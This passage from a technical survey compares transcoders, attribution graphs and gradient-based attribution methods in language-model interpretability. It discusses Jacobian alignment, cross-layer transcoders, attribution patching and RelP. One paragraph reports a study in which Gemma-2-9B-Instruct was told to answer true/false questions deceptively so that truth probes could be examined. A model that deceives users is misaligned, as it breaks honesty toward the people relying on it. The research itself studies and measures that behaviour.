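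This supports using transcoders instead of SAEs for attribution graphs, but the transcoder's result is mixed. Its squared error was only 1%, yet its average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between a true vector and its closest match. Rarely active neurons may explain some of this gap, because they count as much as other neurons in the average but hardly affect the error. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because a perfect transcoder of that size existed.

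The comparison covers vectors and outputs, but the same testbed could also test slopes. As long as the set of active neurons stays the same, the layer's Jacobian is

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \sum_{i\in S(x)} v_i k_i^{\top} .$$

A transcoder with the right vectors and active features would have this Jacobian too. Researchers could also trace a graph through the known neurons and compare it with one traced through the transcoder. Any difference would come from the transcoder, because both graphs would describe the same model on the same prompt.

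### From small systems to large models

Neither system is a good guide to how large the disagreements will be in a large language model. The Lorenz network has no attention or normalisation, so it cannot produce the two differences that a graph leaves out by design. Its three inputs also have fixed meanings, while transcoder features are learned and may be wrong. The sparse transformer has attention and normalisation, but its neurons mostly track simple word patterns, characters and story conventions. Korznikov and colleagues note that a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

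The sparse transformer also has a definite set of true features because its designers imposed one, whereas an ordinary MLP may not have such a set. To study the difference, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer. Each neuron in the copy combined many of the original neurons, about 150 of which accounted for 80% of its activity. Training a transcoder on this dense copy would be a harder and more realistic test, and the true features would still be known.

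Small systems are more useful for ruling out general claims than for confirming them. One counterexample is enough to show that accurate outputs do not guarantee accurate slopes, or that low reconstruction error does not guarantee the right feature vectors. Success on a small system is weaker evidence, because a larger model may not meet the conditions that the small one did.

Nobody has a list of a large model's true features to compare with a transcoder's. But researchers can compute the original MLP's derivatives exactly, up to rounding, so they know what the transcoder's slopes should be.

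## Comparing the derivatives of transcoders and the layers they replace

A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's outputs, so training constrains its derivatives only in the directions in which the training inputs vary. Suppose an MLP computes $f(x) = 2x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example. A transcoder that learns $g(x) = x_1 + x_2$ makes no errors on this data, but its gradient is (1, 1) while the MLP's is (2, 0). Raising $x_1$ alone by 0.1 changes the MLP's output by 0.2 and the transcoder's by 0.1.

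If the training inputs filled a region in every direction and the transcoder's outputs matched the layer's exactly, their derivatives inside that region would have to match too. But in a language model, the inputs are scattered points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the outputs do not match exactly.

### A transcoder that memorises an example

Pressure for sparsity can favour wrong slopes even when a correct solution is available. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU neurons per input:

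$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated example, $p$, was 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The new transcoder had a feature that detected $p$ as a whole and wrote $p$ as a whole:

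$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^{\top}x - b).$$

The features for the three individual inputs had rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$. This solution is sparser because one feature handles an example that the original layer needs three neurons to handle. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the example was repeated and how strongly the loss favoured sparsity.

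With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the output at $p$ is exactly right. The Jacobians at that point, over the first three coordinates, are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first input falls to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph built on this transcoder would trace each output equally to all three inputs, even though each of the layer's outputs depends on only one input.

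Olah calls this mechanistic unfaithfulness, meaning that the replacement gets the right outputs through a different mechanism. Each transcoder replaces a single layer and has to reproduce that layer's output, which limits how much the mechanisms can differ. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

### Jacobian alignment and its ceiling

Like the layers of the sparse transformer, a ReLU or JumpReLU transcoder has a Jacobian with one term for each feature in its active set $A(x)$:

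$$J_t(x) = \sum_{i\in A(x)} d_i\,e_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix that responds only to input changes along the feature's encoder vector $e_i$ and changes the output only along its decoder vector $d_i$.

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian $J_f$, each flattened into a vector. In the toy example, the two vectors have a dot product of 3 and lengths of $\sqrt{3}$ and 3, so the alignment is $3/(\sqrt{3}\times 3) = 0.58$, even though the outputs match perfectly. The squared alignment is the fraction of the MLP Jacobian's sum of squared entries that the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for after the best rescaling, which is one third in this example.

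In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues applied this measure to the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing*. They motivate it with a perturbation test that slightly changes the input to both the transcoder and the layer it replaces, then compares their responses. The measure is the limit of this test as the change shrinks toward zero. Alignment appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew.

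A sparse transcoder cannot reach an alignment of 1. A sum of $k$ rank-one matrices has a rank of at most $k$, while the rank of an MLP's Jacobian can be in the thousands. One can split any matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces, whose sizes are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the best approximation of rank $k$ keeps the $k$ largest pieces. The ceiling on alignment is therefore

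$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}} .$$

For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the ceiling is 0.80 with one active feature and 0.96 with two. The ceiling can be much lower in a language model. An MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 outputs, and if all its singular values were equal, the ceiling for a transcoder with 47 active features would be 0.14.

### Alignment in Gemma 3

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, traces a transcoder's alignment to particular features. The models it covers have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is a product:

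$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i .$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the dot products of the input with two weight vectors, the gate and up vectors, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to the sum of the two vectors when its activation is positive and to their difference when its activation is negative.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They found such features in all 13 open transcoders they surveyed, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the later half of each model's layers, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of the active features.

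They then computed Jacobians for six transcoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, on 64 passages of web text. For Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. The features that copy neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05, although they made up almost half of the active features in the later layers. Squaring these figures gives about 9% of the MLP's Jacobian for the full transcoder and 0.25% for the remaining features. The other transcoders followed the same pattern, and their features that did not copy neurons typically reached about 0.1. Values were higher in the last few layers, which the paper does not explain.

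A few large entries can distort these averages. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features dominated the cosine similarity, and all of them were aligned with the weights of a normalisation layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski rescaled the decoder vectors to remove this effect.

A feature that faithfully combines several neurons can score as well on this measure as one that copies a single neuron. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per neuron. Suppose $N$ neurons contribute equally, with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. A feature that copies one of them has an alignment of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the whole Jacobian. A feature whose encoder and decoder are both equal mixtures of the same ten neurons has the same alignment. Combining neurons therefore does not by itself explain the remaining features' low scores, although the alignment is lower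 if the encoder and decoder combine different neurons.

Pruned neurons did better than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of the original MLP at each token, as many as the transcoder had active features. In the later layers, this pruned MLP's alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's and most of the way to the ceiling. The pruned MLP had an advantage because its Jacobian consists of terms from the original MLP's Jacobian. A gated neuron's slope also varies with the input, while a transcoder feature contributes the same rank-one matrix at every token where it is active. For example, if a neuron's $g_i$ and $u_i$ both double from 2 to 4, its activation rises from about 4 to about 16 and its slope roughly doubles.

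The pruned MLP had inaccurate outputs despite its good slopes. In Gemma 3 4B, its squared error was larger than the variance of the outputs, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction for each layer, the model with pruned MLPs predicted next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than the model with transcoders did, although its layer outputs were still less accurate than the transcoders'. This is consistent with slopes mattering when many replaced layers feed into one another, but the corrections were also fitted to the original model's probabilities, which may explain some of the improvement.

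The remaining features may not be arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same data from different random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. With 262,000 features and a fixed number active at each token, about 21,000 features recurred and about 14,000 were neuron features. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features. Gemma Scope's transcoders use JumpReLU, so many of their remaining features may be reproducible even though their slopes do not match the MLP's.

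### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to change the mechanism, because an early feature can write directly to the output of a later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Lange and colleagues, demonstrates this with a small network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ and the same two for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has one neuron, which adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both XORs are true.

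With enough pressure for sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder kept the second step.

Comparing only the derivatives from the inputs to the answer could miss this failure. For example, the lookup feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 on the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$ and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. Where it is 1, its slopes are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the same as the original network's. But raising the first MLP's output raises the second MLP's output in the original network and has no effect in the graph. Researchers therefore have to compare derivatives layer by layer.

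Lange and colleagues argue that the training loss rewards such shortcuts. The loss penalises active features, and once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the loss. Some versions of the loss also penalise the length of a feature's decoder vectors, but they join the vectors into one before measuring the length. Four decoder vectors of equal length then incur only twice the penalty of one, because $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

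The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had a similar number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all the direct contributions to the top logit in cross-layer graphs, while in per-layer graphs the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the cross-layer version could sometimes be correct.

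Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related preliminary result for open cross-layer transcoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more of a feature's decoder norm went to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron's; the correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But they did not compute Jacobian alignment for these transcoders, and a feature that several layers really compute together might not resemble a single neuron either.

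### Training for better derivatives

Olah proposes adding the mismatch itself to the training loss, as $\|J_f - J_t\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Computing two full Jacobians at every token would be very expensive, but a random vector $v$ gives the same penalty on average. If its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_f v - J_t v\|^2 = \|J_f - J_t\|_F^2 .$$

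Each training step then needs only the two layers' responses to a random direction. In the absolute-value model, this penalty removed the memorised example, but the features for the three individual inputs remained slightly rotated.

The penalty has a loophole because a transcoder can learn features with large weights and very negative offsets. These features are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, but they add large slopes. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If the MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian may have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones from the sharing. Reproducing the small ones would make the transcoder more complex without explaining anything about the active feature.

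Olah tested the penalty only on the toy model. The closest evidence about its drawbacks in a language model comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who trained transcoders on Gemma 3 4B to resemble neurons more closely. Their simplest method started each encoder vector near the input direction of a random neuron. This raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92% and let training reach the same loss faster. A second method kept this starting point and added a loss term that pulled each feature towards a combination of four neurons. It increased the unexplained variance by 0.018 and made next-token predictions less accurate. Its Jacobian alignment was higher than an ordinary transcoder's but only approached that of the simpler method, so the extra loss term had no clear benefit for the slopes.

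Lindsey and colleagues instead used a sparse mixture of linear transforms, in which each active unit multiplies the input by a whole matrix rather than adding one fixed decoder vector. The Jacobian's rank can then be much higher than the number of active units, and alignment was substantially higher than for transcoders with the same number of active features. Matching the number of active units favours the new method, because a single unit in their Claude 3.5 Haiku runs had a rank of 32 to 512. Because the units have no fixed decoder vector, the usual formula for edges does not apply, and the resulting graphs are more unwieldy.

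A third approach leaves the original MLP in place. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{reconstruction errors} + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right| .$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the feature activations of the input and output SAEs, $k$ is the number of active features in each, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes most of the derivatives between features small, so each output feature depends on few input features. These derivatives pass through the original MLP, evaluated at the input SAE's reconstruction, so the penalty does not have to match them to a target.

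The full Jacobians for one training batch would have about a trillion entries, but only $k \times k$ of them at each token can be nonzero. By skipping the rest, Farnik and colleagues could train a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M in 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty added about 9% to the training time. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. The function between the two sets of features was mostly linear, so its derivatives should remain useful for larger changes. The method so far covers a single MLP, whereas an attribution graph connects features throughout the model.

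### Low alignment and larger changes

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they compared only first derivatives and did not test whether transcoders respond correctly to interventions. A transcoder with low alignment can still respond correctly to a large change. Suppose an MLP computes $y = x$, and a JumpReLU transcoder has ten features that switch on at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 10$. Each adds about 1 to the output when it switches on and then stays almost flat. The transcoder's slope is close to zero almost everywhere, but if $x$ rises from 2.5 to 7.5, the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP both rise by about 5. Real transcoders can learn features somewhat like these. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders represented addition with lookup-table features for particular sums, such as 6 + 9.

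This defence works better for the transcoder than for the attribution graph. The graph holds the set of active features fixed and uses their slopes. At $x = 7.5$, it would correctly trace the output to seven active features, but it would trace those features mainly to their constant offsets instead of to $x$, and it would predict that changing $x$ has almost no effect.

Low alignment may also come from input directions that the graph never uses. The numerator of Jacobian alignment is the average of $(J_f v)\cdot(J_t v)$ over the same random vector $v$ as before, so the measure weights all input directions equally. If an MLP copies 100 inputs and a transcoder copies only the first, the alignment is 0.1, even though the transcoder's slopes are right for every feature that writes only to the first input. A more relevant test would compare the two layers' responses along the decoder vectors of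 earlier features active on the same prompt.

In a case study on Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 transcoder features that write to a part of the activation space used for addition. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. Removing what the 63 wrote lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing what the 24 wrote had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are probably artefacts of training. But removing what all 87 wrote lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 apparently mattered once the others were gone. The experiment also did not test the slopes, because it did not measure how the features respond to a changed input.

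*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a test that changes the inputs by a finite amount. It replaces all MLPs at once and evaluates the result twice, first with the original model's activations as input to each replacement, then with activations that include the errors of earlier replacements. A third evaluation replaces one MLP at a time. Replacements that reproduced every MLP exactly would score about the same in all three. But a difference between the scores could have causes other than wrong slopes, because output errors would carry forward even through layers with perfect slopes.

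## Comparing attribution and gradient rankings on language models

Derivatives of single layers do not show how features rank by their effect on the whole model's output. To study this, researchers can score the same features by several rules and compare the rankings. Most such studies use SAE features, neurons or attention heads instead of transcoder features. However, their scoring rules differ in some of the same ways as attribution graphs and gradients, such as whether they account for changes in attention.

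### SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored SAE features in GPT-2 Small by these three rules. The features came from a 32,768-feature SAE on the residual stream at layer 7 and were read at the last token of film reviews from SST-2. The scores explain the output of probes, small classifiers that predict from the features whether a review is positive, rather than the language model's own output. One probe was linear, and the other had 32 hidden neurons and took 116 features as input.

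On the linear probe, the three rules reduce to one formula. The probe computes $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$, so its derivative with respect to feature $j$ is $w_j$ everywhere. If $\mu_j$ is the feature's baseline, here its mean activation over 100 training reviews, then gradient times the distance from the baseline is

$$w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j).$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, and averaging has no effect when the gradient is constant. SHAP averages the effect of moving feature $j$ from its baseline over all combinations of the other features, and for a sum, this effect is the same for every combination. The scores differed by at most about five parts in a million, and the rank correlation was exactly 1. Xie and Al-Moubayed treat this result as a check on their code, not as evidence that the methods agree in general.

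On the nonlinear probe, the Spearman correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times activation, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times activation. None of the three methods' scores correlated with the size of the probe's first-layer weights (0.04 or less). All of these correlations use absolute scores after averaging over 2,000 reviews.

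Some of this agreement probably comes from noise. On the linear probe, the averaged score is $w_j$ times the difference between the feature's mean over the 2,000 reviews and its mean over the 100 baseline reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the expected difference is zero and the sign of the observed difference is random. Rules that multiply by the same random differences will rank features similarly.

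This would also explain a puzzling intervention result. Xie and Al-Moubayed changed each feature in GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The linear probe's weights correlated at 0.41 with the signed effects, but multiplying those weights by the averaged distance from the baseline reduced the correlation to −0.05. For absolute values, the attributions did slightly better, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 across the two probes.

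Scores for single reviews do not cancel in this way, but among active features their correlation with the signed effects was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention. They are right, but their experiment does not show that the attributions were wrong. The attributions were computed for a probe, while the interventions changed the language model's output, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other.

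Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect. When they added a clause containing a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that changed from random ones fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.52. The difference makes sense if the deletion mostly switches features off, because an inactive feature has little attribution. An attribution graph has the same limitation, since it normally includes only active features.

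### Features a probe relies on and features the output is sensitive to

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between probe and model directly. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false, and took an existing linear probe for truth. They then ranked 16,384 SAE features at layer 20 by two scores:

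$$|w^{\top}d_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\right| .$$

The first ranking scores each feature by the alignment between the probe's weight vector $w$ and the feature's decoder vector $d_i$. The second uses the average absolute sensitivity to the feature of $y$, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.10.

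Neither score includes the activation, so this low correlation cannot come from comparing a sensitivity with an attribution. But the correlation makes the probe and the gradient look more different than they are. Both scores are projections of the same decoder vector, one onto the probe's weight vector and the other onto the gradient. If decoder vectors pointed in random directions and the gradient were the same for every statement, a cosine similarity of 0.4 between the probe's weight vector and the gradient would produce a Spearman correlation of only 0.10 between the absolute projections.

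Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for 16 random features. The first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half.

They also trained a sparse mask that selected features by both their alignment with the probe and their activation. Removing the mask's top 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 most aligned features. This would be expected if contributions predict the effect of removal better than alignment does, because removing a feature takes away its whole activation, so removing an inactive feature has no effect even if it is well aligned.

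### Attribution patching and its corrections

Most comparisons of rules on language models use pairs of prompts, such as one sentence with two names swapped. Activation patching takes a component's activation $n'$ from the altered prompt, inserts it into a run on the original prompt in place of $n$, and measures the change in the output. This is exact but needs a new run for every component, and Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

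$$\hat{\Delta} = (n' - n)^{\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial n} .$$

The gradient here is the full one, with its weakness for saturated attention. AtP\*, the 2024 method of Kramár and colleagues, includes their correction for altered queries and keys. With $p_k$ for the original attention weights and $p'_k$ for the recomputed ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial p_k} .$$

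Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Kramár and colleagues used the estimates to decide which components to test first with exact patching. They also patched random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what they had missed.

Integrated gradients can also reduce errors from saturation, but it has several versions for components inside a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish three:

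- Conductance moves the model's input gradually from the altered prompt to the original. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the component's change in that step.
- IG-inputs follows the same path but averages the gradient first, then multiplies by the component's total change.
- IG-activations moves only the component itself and leaves the rest of the prompt alone.

Suppose the input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, a component computes $a = x^2$, and the output is $a^2$. The component accounts for the whole change of 1, and conductance and IG-activations both give it a score of 1. IG-inputs gives it 2/3, because it does not account for the component changing faster near the end. Conductance and IG-activations can also differ from each other. If the output is $ab$ and both components rise from 0 to 1 together, conductance gives each component 0.5, and the scores add up to the output. IG-activations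 gives each component 1, because setting either one back to 0 removes the whole output. IG-activations is therefore the natural version to compare with patching one component at a time, and conductance with contributions that have to add up.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same formula and amount of compute as attribution patching but changes the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the rules for this pass from layer-wise relevance propagation. The method freezes normalisation denominators, as an attribution graph does. For activation functions of the form $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, it also freezes $\sigma(x)$, which replaces the slope at the current point with $f(x)/x$, the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point.

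A frozen slope can predict the effect of a large change better than the true slope. The Swish function from the earlier example rises by 0.238 as $x$ goes from −2 to 0. The frozen slope at −2 predicts this rise exactly, while the true slope predicts a fall of about 0.18. The frozen slope is exact only for a change to zero, but patching also makes large changes, so a modified gradient may predict the effects of patching better than the true gradient.

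Gated MLPs need another rule because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If the two are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times input gives 6 for each and 12 in total. RelP halves the gradient at such products so that the scores add up to 6. The halved gradient is less accurate for small changes. Raising both quantities by 1% raises the product by about 0.12, but the halved gradient predicts 0.06. The halving repeats at each gated MLP, so a path through three of them gets one eighth of the weight it would have without the rule. A ranking by RelP can therefore differ from a ranking by the frozen gradient even when both are computed correctly.

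| Rule | Attention patterns | Normalisation | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Slope at the current point | Slope at the current point | Slope at the current point |
| AtP\* | Recomputed exactly for altered queries and keys, otherwise as above | Slope at the current point | Slope at the current point |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes averaged along a path | Slopes averaged along a path | Slopes averaged along a path |
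| RelP | Slope at the current point | Frozen | Slope from the origin, halved at gates |
| Attribution graph | Frozen | Frozen | Transcoder slopes |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, two people are somewhere, one gives something away, and the model has to name the other. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

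| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
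| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. It did not hold the attention patterns fixed, so its advantage came from how it handled normalisation and the MLPs. Both methods did much worse on Qwen2-7B than on most of the smaller models, so the high correlations may not hold at larger scale.

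### Where the rankings disagree

Attribution patching was already close to activation patching for attention outputs in most models. The large differences were in the residual stream and the MLPs. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a benchmark that includes IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They trained a ranking of whole MLP layers and attention heads so that keeping any number of the top components would preserve the model's answer when the rest took their values from an altered prompt. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the trained ranking did, but ranked MLP layers differently. Exact interventions and the stronger gradient methods gave rankings similar to the trained one for both.

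A few components may explain much of the low MLP correlation. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small works as an extension of the token embedding, and Nanda found attribution patching unreliable there. One layer with a large effect and a bad estimate can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, so a value of 0.195 does not imply that the estimates were poor for every MLP layer.

Attribution patching also makes errors on attention heads. Zhang and Wang compared it with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, mostly scoring attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. On a smaller set of tasks, Kendall correlations between the two methods over all heads ranged from 0.35 to 0.72.

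The top of a ranking can still be mostly right. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads. One of its mistakes was a head that detects repeated tokens. This head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved the head up to 12th.

Integrated gradients left more error than theory predicts. Zhang and Wang moved one head's activation at a time, so with enough steps the method should reproduce the exact effect. With ten steps, the error on IOI in GPT-2 fell from 18% to 3%, but on factual recall in Gemma 2 2B it fell only from 52% to 41%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it was still about 19% with roughly 40 steps. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path or the two measurements differ in some other way, such as numerical precision. Until someone finds the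 cause, these errors are a poor measure of how nonlinear the models are.

Changing the backward pass does not always help. Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, another method that modifies the gradient, and it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They point out that its designers meant it to find connections between components, not to estimate each component's effect.

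### Circuits of about 100 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues applied RelP to individual MLP neurons. Unlike Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, they also froze the attention patterns, so their backward pass holds the same parts constant as an attribution graph does. However, it goes through the original MLPs with modified slopes and has no reconstruction errors.

The main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. It ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, set all but the highest-ranked ones to their average activation, and measured how much of the original logit difference remained on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 preserved nearly all of the difference. RelP found smaller circuits than integrated gradients did, with one backward pass instead of ten.

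The choice of unit mattered more than the choice of rule. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output vector, even when both used integrated gradients. With RelP, neurons also matched SAE features, which weakens the case that attribution needs a trained dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

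RelP scored connections between neurons best when MLP outputs were frozen, which leaves only direct effects, as in an attribution graph. This version preserved over 80% of the logit difference with about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

RelP's advantage over the full gradient did not extend to larger components. On the benchmark of attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and attribution patching both averaged 0.08 for Llama 3.1, where 0 is perfect. RelP was better on two of the five tasks, worse on two and equal on one. A modified gradient may matter most for small units or for the MLP-heavy parts of a computation, but these experiments vary too many things at once to show which.

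### What frozen attention hides

Keeping the right neurons does not explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give two prompts for which an attribution graph is nearly useless because attention is frozen.

The first text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends at the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". Models do this with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

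The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" mainly to a feature that activates on tokens following "(b)", and does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three other features that appear to activate on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. On a prompt like this, a graph could match the frozen gradient perfectly even though both omit the step a researcher cares about.

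The full gradient can reveal such a step, but not reliably. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows that the gradient can disappear in the softmax. If $s_j$ is the attention score for position $j$ and $p_j$ is its weight, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = p_j\sum_k p_k\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial p_j} - \frac{\partial y}{\partial p_k}\right).$$

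Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two mentions of "Aunt Sally", attending to "Sally" each time. If $\partial y/\partial p$ is 2 for both attention weights, each weight matters a great deal. But lowering one attention score only moves attention to the other mention, so the derivative with respect to either score is zero. A small difference between the full and frozen gradients therefore doesn't rule out that attention matters, although a large difference is a sign that it does.

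To explain the attention itself, researchers can break each score down into pairs of features. A score is the dot product of a query from the current position and a key from another, and both are linear in the features once normalisation is frozen. Ge and colleagues wrote it in 2024 as a sum, which up to constant scaling is

$$s = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} a_p\,a_q\; d_p^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_q ,$$

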